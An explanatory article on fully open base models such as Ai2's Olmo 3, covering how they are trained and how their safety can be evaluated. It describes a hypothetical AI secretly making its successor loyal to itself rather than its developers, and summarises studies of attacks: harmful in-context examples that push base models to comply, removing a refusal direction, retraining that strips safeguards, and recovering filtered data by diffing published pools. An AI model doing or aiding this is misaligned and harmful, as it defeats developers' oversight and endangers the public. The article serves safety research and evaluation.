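# Fully open base models such as OLMo, and whether they need a safety evaluation before use

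## Base models and what "fully open" means

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse requests. It continues whatever text it receives. Most people never use one directly, because the chatbots they use are base models with further training. Some developers publish their base models for anyone to download, and a few also publish the training data, the code and snapshots of the model taken during training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, does all of this with its Olmo family (formerly spelled OLMo, for "open language model"). Researchers value these releases, but the models lack most of the training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests, which raises the question of whether they should be tested for safety before use.

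### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model on the longer sequence. Base models and chatbots both generate text this way.

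Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the model from which the probabilities come ("7B" means seven billion of them). The training program feeds the model a real document and computes a penalty at each position t:

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that comes next in the text, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for one it gave a probability of 1/100. The program adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

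The training objective has no term for truth, helpfulness or harm. A page of abuse counts as much as an encyclopaedia entry of the same length, unless the developer keeps it out of the data. The objective still produces a useful model because the penalty on a physics paper stays high until the model has learned some physics.

### One model from start to finish

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, 7B and 32B. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes making the base model in three stages.

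Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Base in three stages. Pretraining, by far the longest, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedic text. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens that Ai2 selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. These included some instruction data and worked reasoning, so the base model has already been trained on a little of the material used to train chatbots. The last stage used very long documents to extend the amount of text the model can handle at once to about 65,000 tokens.

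Post-training starts from the base model and uses up to three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example prompts with good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers, a program checks them (for instance, against the known solution to a maths problem), and training makes correct answers more likely.

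Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Base further in three ways. Olmo 3 Think writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct, built for chat and for calling outside tools, answers directly. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ai2 skipped the fine-tuning on examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, mainly so that researchers could study its effects.

| Stage | Training data | What Ai2 releases |
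|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix, up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Intermediate checkpoints |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, 100 billion tokens | Intermediate checkpoints and the midtrained model |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix, 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) | Intermediate checkpoints and Olmo 3 Base |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR for reasoning | Dolci Think | A model after each step, ending in Olmo 3 Think |
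| SFT, DPO and RLVR for direct answers | Dolci Instruct | A model after each step, ending in Olmo 3 Instruct |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | Dolci RL-Zero | Olmo 3 RL-Zero, in versions for maths, code, instruction following and a general mix |

Training the base model accounts for most of the cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the full run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days. Post-training took the other nine, which included repeated runs to find good settings. Anyone can therefore download Olmo 3 Base for free and redo only the post-training to suit their needs, which costs much less.

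An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Each can be downloaded separately. For example, the sample code in the model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a small earlier model, fetches the checkpoint labelled with step 20,000 and 42 billion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examines 42 checkpoints of Olmo 3, from step 0, before any training, through all three stages of base training. Downloading checkpoints doesn't require Ai2's approval. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses Olmo base models and their post-trained versions from 1B to 32B, reports that none of the checkpoints it uses has an access gate.

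### The same question, put to both

Ai2's card for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, includes sample code that asks the model who would win in a fight, a dinosaur or a cow named Moo Moo. An instruct model answers the question, probably by picking the dinosaur and explaining why. The card also warns that users can easily prompt such models into producing harmful content.

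When a base model receives the same line as bare text, nothing marks it as a request. Lines like it often appear online in lists of similar lines, so the model may continue with a second question about a shark and a horse. Or it may write the next post in a forum thread, which may not answer the question. It may also answer, since answers follow questions in many documents. The user can make an answer much more likely by formatting the prompt as a quiz sheet, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it.

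Base and instruct models behave differently because of their training and input format, though both work by predicting tokens. When someone writes to an instruct model, the software adds special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and post-training has made a helpful reply the probable continuation after those markers. The sample code on the model card for Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, a base model, passes in the fragment "Language modeling is" and lets the model finish the sentence. The sample code for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* uses the same fragment, and an instruct model will continue it too.

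### Closed, open-weight and fully open

How far a model has come through training is one matter, and how much its developer publishes about it is another.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that withhold their models and the data and techniques behind them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but withholds the training data and often much of the training recipe. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the best-known open-weight families, and Google's Gemma is another.

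The developer of a fully open model also publishes its training data and code. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, which announced the release, uses this definition and names two other examples, Marin from Stanford and Apertus from the Swiss AI initiative. The research group EleutherAI had already published the data and code for Pythia, a suite of models it released in 2023. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six fully open models. They range from one for smartwatches to one with 375 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest Olmo.

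Ai2 goes further than its own definition requires and aims to release every stage, checkpoint, dataset and software dependency, which it calls the model flow. For example, for each stage of Olmo 3's base training, it publishes both the pool of text it drew from (about 9 trillion tokens for pretraining) and the mix of tokens that actually went into the model. Researchers need the mix to establish what the model was trained on, because the pool alone would show only what it might have been trained on.

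In practice, the boundaries between these categories are unclear. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* describes openness as a gradient across data, code, weights and documentation, and the European Open Source AI Index likewise rates each release component by component. A developer's reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular release is fully open, as some of Ai2's models show. Its Tülu 3 models come with open post-training data, code and recipes, but the 8B version starts from a Llama base model whose pretraining data Meta has not published. Ai2 also describes AstaBrief, a model it released in October 2026 for writing scientific reports, as open-weights only.

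"Base" does not imply "fully open", or the reverse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, includes base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, which are open-weight rather than fully open. Alibaba released a base version of Qwen 3 at 8B but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, none at 32B, which is part of the appeal of Olmo 3 Base 32B. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 at Ai2, suggests in his Interconnects post *Olmo 3* (2025) that the 32B base could be the most influential part of the release, because some standard sizes had not had a new leading base model since Qwen 2.5 in 2024.

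### The Olmo family since 2024

Ai2 released the first OLMo in February 2024 with the full training data, the training logs and more than 500 checkpoints for each base model, one for every 1,000 steps. The release also included an instruction-tuned version at 7B. Ai2 later released OLMoE, the family's first mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only part of the network for each token).

Ai2 released OLMo 2 in November 2024 at 7B and 13B, and added 32B and 1B versions in the spring of 2025. Ai2's *OLMo 2* presents the 32B model as the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. The claim is about the post-trained model, and both OpenAI models were far from the frontier by then. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. A month later Ai2 published Olmo 3.1, which extended the reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model by 21 days and added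 a 32B Instruct model. Both 3.1 models start from the base model Ai2 had already released.

In March 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) announced a 7B model that combines the usual transformer attention with recurrent layers, which need less compute on long inputs. According to Ai2 (2026), it matches Olmo 3 on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the newest release, dated 30 November 2026, which consists of five base models between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints in total. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-processor machine. Ai2 offers the suite as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU and so is of little use for studying how newer abilities arise.

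### Why researchers want them

Ai2 has given much the same reason from the start. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first model, called full access "critical to the scientific study of these models", including their biases and risks. By November 2026, Ai2 could cite outside groups that had used its releases to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, which it thinks would otherwise have stayed hidden. The research supports much of this argument, though it comes from a developer arguing for its own product.

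The clearest case is tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) worked with Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech to find which parts of the training data support Olmo 3's social reasoning, its ability to interpret what people feel and intend. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the team sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents, spread over 576 categories of topic and format, and estimated how strongly each one influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. Social reasoning drew more on literature, writing about social life, customer-support exchanges and question-and-answer threads, while the other benchmarks drew more on technical and scientific exposition.

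The team then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its social-reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Riedl calls this partial causal validation. That seems right, because the sample covers less than half a percent of the documents and the method is too noisy to be reliable for any single one. Still, nobody outside Alibaba or Meta could run even this limited test on Qwen or Llama.

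To study how training changes a model, researchers need only the weights of the base model and the finished model, and the sycophancy study gets both from open-weight families. To find out which training stage caused a change, they also need the checkpoints in between. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. For the three whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage (OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B), it also tracks the change stage by stage.

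Researchers who also have the training examples can look for the causes of a model's behavior in the data. According to Ai2 (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found that preference training had improved Olmo's general capabilities but had also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this shift to individual examples in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire could find this flaw in the data only because Ai2 had published the examples.

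Others want a base model for their own post-training, where undisclosed data causes a subtler problem. Much research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight base models. If the benchmark questions were already in the midtraining data, a model can improve on them for reasons unrelated to the new method. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which spurious rewards raised scores as effectively as true ones, and list this kind of contamination as a cause. For RL-Zero, they therefore removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning problems and all of the base model's training data, which is possible only with access to that data.

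Anyone with the hardware can use all of this for any purpose, including harm, which raises three separate safety questions. The first is what Olmo 3 Base can do when someone prompts or retrains it to cause harm, a factual question that tests can at least partly answer. The second is what Ai2 has a responsibility to test before a release, which depends on the cost, what other models already make possible, and who else could do the testing. The third is what a transparency rating should credit. Such a rating measures disclosure, so a developer could publish six trillion tokens of training data, state that it had run no safety evaluation, and earn a high score while nobody knew whether the model was dangerous.

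## What a model has and lacks without alignment training

Alignment training gives a chatbot three things that a base model such as Olmo 3 Base lacks. The first is trained refusal. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, it is likely to answer "I can't help with that" because its developer trained it on similar refusals. The second is a stable role. The chatbot answers as the same assistant from one message to the next, while a base model writes in whatever voice the preceding text suggests. The third is a preference for harmless answers. Many questions can be answered carefully or recklessly, and preference training makes the careful answer more probable.

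A base model has the facts, skills and biases it learned from its data. It may know a good deal of chemistry and write working code. If the training text mostly calls nurses "she", the model will give "she" a higher probability than "he" after a sentence about a nurse. Post-training adds to this and removes little of it, which *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) sums up as "alignment is not unlearning".

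### How a base model differs from its chat version

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 questions. For each token of each answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

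The base model also ranked that token first in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the two models matched on the name of the breed and most of the facts about its size. The tokens on which they differed were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The models differed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on.

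Lin and colleagues take this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that alignment training mainly teaches a model which style to answer in. The evidence is good for knowledge, but for safety it is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because whether an answer is a refusal depends on a few words near the beginning, where the two models differ most. The test also gave the base model the chat model's answer so far at every step. Almost any language model will finish a refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", but a base model might never have started one on its own.

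### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

Lin and colleagues also tried to make base models answer instructions as an assistant would, without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then shows three questions with well-written answers. One of the questions is morally troubling, and its answer offers sympathy, better options and a warning. The model continues the pattern, an effect called in-context learning.

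The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and compared URIAL with simpler prompts and with the developers' post-trained versions. The simplest prompt was just the question in a template that marked where the answer should start. Another added a few plain example answers, and a third included the examples most similar to the question from a collection of 800,000. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful or provocative instructions for safety on the same scale.

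Given only the question, Llama 2 70B scored 3.70 for helpfulness and 1.50 for safety. With URIAL it scored 4.72 and 4.96, compared with 4.50 and 5.00 for Meta's chat version. Mistral 7B with URIAL beat Mistral's own instruct model on all six measures. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, while ordinary examples raised it only to 1.97 and the fetched examples to 2.17.

In one variant of URIAL, Lin and colleagues kept the description of the assistant but used only one example, about renewable energy, and Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 for safety. The model can hardly have learned to handle harmful requests from that example. It had apparently learned how a careful assistant responds during pretraining, and the prompt only had to elicit that behavior.

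Language models did the scoring, which is a weakness, although human reviewers approved 94.1% of the GPT-4 explanations they checked. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need post-training. But in their examples, post-training also made some responses worse. Mistral's instruct model wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

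URIAL makes a base model safe entirely through the prompt, so it protects only people who choose to use that prompt. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out or write a different one.

### The same technique with harmful examples

In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued against the common assumption that base models follow instructions too badly to be of much use to someone with bad intentions. They tested five base models (Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, Baichuan2 7B and InternLM 7B) on 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy violations and economic harm.

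The researchers' own method puts three handwritten examples in the prompt, each showing an assistant answering a harmful question at length. They compared it with asking the question alone, with URIAL and with three plainer example answers. A fifth condition, Shadow Alignment, used each model's chat version, retrained on a small harmful dataset. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail. An answer scored 5 for relevance if it did what the malicious user wanted, and 1 if it refused or digressed.

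These are the results for the largest model, Llama 2 70B:

| Condition | Relevance | Detail | Average of all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 3.55 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| URIAL | 1.22 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Three plainer examples | 4.72 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Chat version retrained on harmful data | 3.14 | 2.28 | 3.70 |
| Three detailed harmful examples | 4.22 | 3.30 | 4.20 |

The average score that Wang and colleagues use to measure risk is misleading, because a clear and accurate refusal earns high marks for clarity and factuality. That is why URIAL averages higher than the bare question in the table, even though the model with URIAL obeyed almost no requests. Wang and colleagues' method has the highest average on all five models, but relevance and detail are better guides to risk. The plainer examples already produced the most obedience, and the longer ones mostly added detail.

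Even so, the assumption that Wang and colleagues challenged looks wrong. The five base models scored between 3.05 and 3.93 for relevance with only a template around the question. With the detailed examples, they followed requests more closely than the retrained chat models in every case. The method required no training data or retraining hardware. Using more than three examples made little difference, and the method also worked in Chinese, German and French.

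It is much less clear how dangerous the answers were. GPT-4, rather than a chemist or a malware analyst, judged their accuracy, and the study included no comparison with a person using a search engine. The study is therefore good evidence about propensity but weak evidence about hazardous capability. Wang and colleagues regard base models as essential for research and industry, and they call for defences that leave access open rather than for developers to stop releasing them.

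Together, the two studies show that a base model's safety depends on the prompt. Llama 2 70B was nearly as safe as Meta's chat version when one block of text preceded the question, but gave compliant, detailed answers when a different block did. An evaluation of a base model as is therefore has to report what was in the prompt, because the result means little without it.

Both studies also used old models, from 2023, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to newer and larger ones. A related test from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished text for a base model to complete, and a conventionally trained 1.7B model produced harmful completions 44% of the time. However, this was a small research model, and the test was different from those in the earlier studies. Two changes since Llama 2 make it hard to predict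 how a model like Olmo 3 Base would respond. Developers now include instruction data in midtraining, which should make a base model better at following instructions. The web also contains far more chatbot output, including refusals, which could make a base model refuse more requests.

### Base models trained on instructions

Assistant-style text makes up more than a quarter of the 100 billion tokens used in midtraining Olmo 3 Base. Ettinger and colleagues list 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, and 1.1 billion from the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, one of Ai2's post-trained model families. About 8.3 billion are reasoning traces, including some from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. Another 13.9 billion are synthetic questions and answers, some of which GPT-4o mini produced by turning Reddit threads into multiple-choice quizzes.

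Ai2 included the instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The Tülu 3 data came as conversations, whose messages Ai2 joined with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use. The base model was therefore trained on many requests followed directly by answers, with no markers attributing the answers to an assistant. It's probably more likely than Llama 2 was to answer a bare question, but it still has no fixed role to answer from.

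A model that has trained on instructions but hasn't begun post-training is still a base model if the word refers to a stage of training. If the word were reserved for models that have never trained on instructions, hardly any model would qualify, because ordinary web pages are full of questions with answers underneath. Defining "base" by stage is more workable, but the label is then little help in predicting how the model will behave, and anyone who wants to know has to look at the data or test the model.

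The Tülu 3 sample is only about 0.02% of Olmo 3 Base's training data, but small amounts of data can matter a great deal when they come late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about how AI systems behave to the training data of 6.9B models. About 500 million tokens of these documents at the very end of base training changed the base model's answers more than roughly ten times as many tokens spread over the whole run. Ai2's 1.1 billion tokens of chatbot training data also came late, so they could have a noticeable effect.

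Whether that effect includes refusal depends on how many refusals are in the sample, which anyone can count in the published data.

### Base models that refuse anyway

Some base models refuse harmful requests although nobody deliberately trained them to. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the base models it covers refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests. The gap between the base models' two rates shows that they were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that was merely producing confused text would refuse both about equally often.

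Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Strengthening the activations along that direction makes a model refuse, and removing it stops refusals. In the post, the researchers took the direction from a chat model and used it to both cause and prevent refusals in the corresponding base model. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, appeared to be an exception.

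Newer base models may refuse harmful requests partly because they have read many of ChatGPT's refusals online, but this can't be the full explanation. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers reports that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, even though its training data, the Pile, is older than ChatGPT. Another commenter offers a simpler explanation, that human assistants also refuse requests and a model trained on human writing will have learned this.

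The comments also raise doubts about whether Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 are purely base models, since their developers disclose little about pretraining. If they mixed refusals into the midtraining data, the 48% would partly be a result of that training. Repeating the experiment on Olmo 3 Base and its checkpoints would avoid this doubt.

Refusals are fragile in a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. When the researcher gave Pythia a one-sentence description of a helpful and polite assistant, it went from refusing 13% of harmful requests to refusing all of them, although many of the refusals were clumsy. This suggests that a different prompt could easily lower the rate. Olmo 3 Base may well refuse some harmful requests as released, but that would be more reassuring about careless use than about deliberate misuse.

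### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the data

So far, all the safety in these models has come from prompts or by accident. A developer can also deliberately build safety into pretraining, which ratings would miss if they counted only post-training measures. The most common way is to filter the data so that the model never reads certain material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, without instruction training, so the results apply directly to base models.

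Their filter works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a target. They used 24,453 documents of dual-use biology that come with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that stands in for knowledge of biological weapons.
2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads those documents and lists their key terms.
3. A simple program searches every training document for the terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which covers about 92% of the pretraining data.
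4. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted material. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology texts, so that it would learn to let those through.
5. The program drops the documents that score above a threshold. The developer fills the gap with other text and trains the model on the result.

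The third step saves money because a word search takes very little compute and leaves far fewer documents for the classifier to check. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. For the main pretraining data, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the shorter final stage, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

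Filtering reduced the knowledge it targeted. On a form of WMDP-Bio in which the model can't compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice form, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. General knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not decline overall.

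Filtering stood out for its resistance to retraining, which matters most for an open model. Attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the material they had filtered out, and the filtered models still resisted. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. This is probably because post-training hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little retraining exposes it again, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

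Many people could afford the retraining, which took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, but they expect the main obstacle to be getting the data. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

Full openness could weaken that argument. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release their dataset of filtered documents. If Ai2 filtered dangerous biology out of its training mix but left it in the pool it also publishes, an attacker could recover the missing documents by comparing the two. A fully open developer that wants this protection would probably have to withhold part of its raw data and explain what it withheld and why.

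Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right research abstract but could hardly answer without it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. However, no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. That's a fair point about a single abstract, but less so about a stronger model that could combine many.

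The cost of filtering is modest. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the computation that went into training, but its share of processor time is larger. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or about 2,900 processor-hours, while Tice and colleagues put a training run of the same size at about 20,000. Filtering would therefore take roughly 14% as much processor time as training, and cost around $6,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. A developer pays this once per dataset, however many models it then trains.

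Several leading developers have said that they filter pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues (2025), none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked. A fully open developer could easily disclose more, and users would then learn something about the base model itself.

### Teaching safer behaviour in pretraining

Filtering is much less effective against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Maini and colleagues scored every document in their data for harmfulness, from 0 to 5. Training only on documents that scored 0 raised the rate of harmful answers from 38.8% to 43.8%. They think a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

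O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that reconciles this with their own success. Instructions for growing a pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. But rudeness or willingness to help with a crime takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that a model can generalise from entirely safe text to unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety into the pretraining text at regular intervals.

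Maini and colleagues also added material. They had a language model rewrite mildly harmful pages to explain the harm. For example, a page about a lynching postcard became a conversation between a parent and a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and wrote educational articles on the same themes. Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so that a program generating text can steer away from continuations where the model is about to produce the tag.

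In the completion test, the conventional 1.7B model gave harmful text 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with these measures. The benefit also persisted after later training. Maini and colleagues gave both models ordinary safety training, after which both scored well, and then trained them on school maths problems. The maths training alone undid much of the safety training in the conventional model, raising its rate of harmful answers to 38.8%, compared with 8.4% for the other model. Rewriting pages lowered the rate from 38.8% to 33.6%, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational articles lowered it to 20.0%. The tags accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

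This model is even less clearly a "base" model than Olmo 3, because it learned from thousands of explicit refusals before post-training began. It also has two weaknesses as a safeguard for open weights. First, the software that generates the text does the steering by the tag, and a hostile user can replace that software. Second, maths problems are only an accidental threat. When O'Brien and colleagues deliberately attacked models from the same project, filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered ones, and attacks that put a series of examples in the prompt still worked.

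Tice and colleagues studied a different kind of bad behaviour, the kind safety researchers fear from AI systems acting on their own. They asked whether training a model on many stories about AI misbehaving makes it behave worse. They defined a base model's "alignment prior" as the mix of good and bad behaviour it draws on when a prompt asks it to play a particular character. To measure this, they wrote 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant chooses between two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own.

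The researchers trained four 6.9B models that differed only in their training data about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AI systems faced choices like those in the questions and chose badly or well. Olmo 3 models wrote some of these documents. The documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest to test whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows the share of questions on which each base model picked the bad action.

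| Pretraining data | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, as it had for Maini and colleagues. The effect also lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models on the data that Ai2 had used for Olmo 3 Instruct, and told them in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with good examples. Adding the examples lowered the average score across seven ability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Most of the benefit came from documents added near the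 end of base training, so a developer could try this without starting again.

Stories of AI behaving badly had a weaker effect, raising the rate by only six points on the questions they covered and not at all on the others. The experiment is also simple, with two options per question and one training run per condition. The model with good examples was trained on nearly 3,000 documents for each situation in the first set of questions, so the 9% could partly reflect recognition of those situations. The held-back questions reduce this concern, though they have the same format.

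For someone deciding whether Olmo 3 Base is safe to release, the larger limitation is that these scenarios measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, not its knowledge of pathogens or malware. Every prompt also casts the model as an AI assistant, but a user who wants help with a crime can cast it as something else, or supply a few examples of an assistant that does whatever it is told.

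## What a safety evaluation can measure in a base model

An evaluation can measure how often Olmo 3 Base writes harmful text and how much dangerous knowledge it has, even though the model has no refusal training to test. Researchers designed many safety tests for chatbots, so a base model that produces little harmful text on such a test may be harmless, or it may have failed to recognise the question.

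### Propensity, capability and safeguards

Propensity is how often a model produces harmful output under stated conditions of use. For a base model, those conditions include the prompt.

Hazardous capability is knowledge or skill that would help someone cause serious harm, whether or not the model readily provides it. A chatbot that refuses every question about growing a pathogen but could answer most of them correctly has high hazardous capability and low propensity. A very small model may comply with every request but give incorrect answers about chemistry.

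The strength of a safeguard is how much harmful output it prevents and how much effort it takes to defeat. To measure it, an evaluator compares a model that has the safeguard with the same model without it. This comparison is impossible for a base model whose developer never added a safeguard, so the strength is undefined and the accurate entry is "not applicable". A zero would mean that a safeguard was tested and had no effect, as with a chatbot whose refusal training had failed completely.

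Filtering the pretraining data gives some base models a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the effect of their filtering because they had also trained an otherwise similar model on unfiltered data. Models like Pythia sometimes refuse requests by accident. Nobody designed these refusals as protection, and changing the prompt can greatly change how often they occur, so they count as propensity rather than as a safeguard.

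### What the common tests do

Five tests come up repeatedly in safety reports on open models. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on version 1.5 of the Swiss Apertus models, uses all five. It gives scores on three of them (ToxiGen, BBQ and WMDP) for base models as well as post-trained ones.

The tests use two kinds of scoring. In likelihood scoring, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Any base model can be tested this way, since it already computes probabilities for text. In generative scoring, the model writes a response and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the response is harmful. A base model can be tested this way too, but the result depends much more on how the evaluator sets up the test.

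RealToxicityPrompts is the only one of the five whose basic task is to continue a piece of text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced it as a set of 100,000 prompts for testing how readily pretrained language models produce toxic language. Each prompt is the first part of a sentence, and the model writes the rest. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a large pretrained model, describes the scoring. A classifier called the Perspective API estimates the probability that people would find the continuation rude, disrespectful or likely to make them leave a conversation. It also scores the prompt so that researchers can compare the two.

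The toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. An average over all prompts therefore depends heavily on how many toxic prompts the evaluator included, and the rate for harmless prompts is more useful. The chance of seeing at least one toxic continuation also depends on the number of attempts. If 1% of a model's continuations are toxic, that chance is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, in 25 attempts. According to *GLaM*, even a 1% rate would probably be a serious problem for an application.

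For a base model, this is a meaningful but narrow measure of propensity. Polite instructions for poisoning someone would get a very low toxicity score. The meaning of the score also depends on which classifier assigns it. Xu and colleagues replaced Perspective with a version of Llama Guard, which detects unsafe content, and found toxicity between 0.2% and 1.1% in the post-trained models they compared. Those figures are not comparable with older ones from Perspective.

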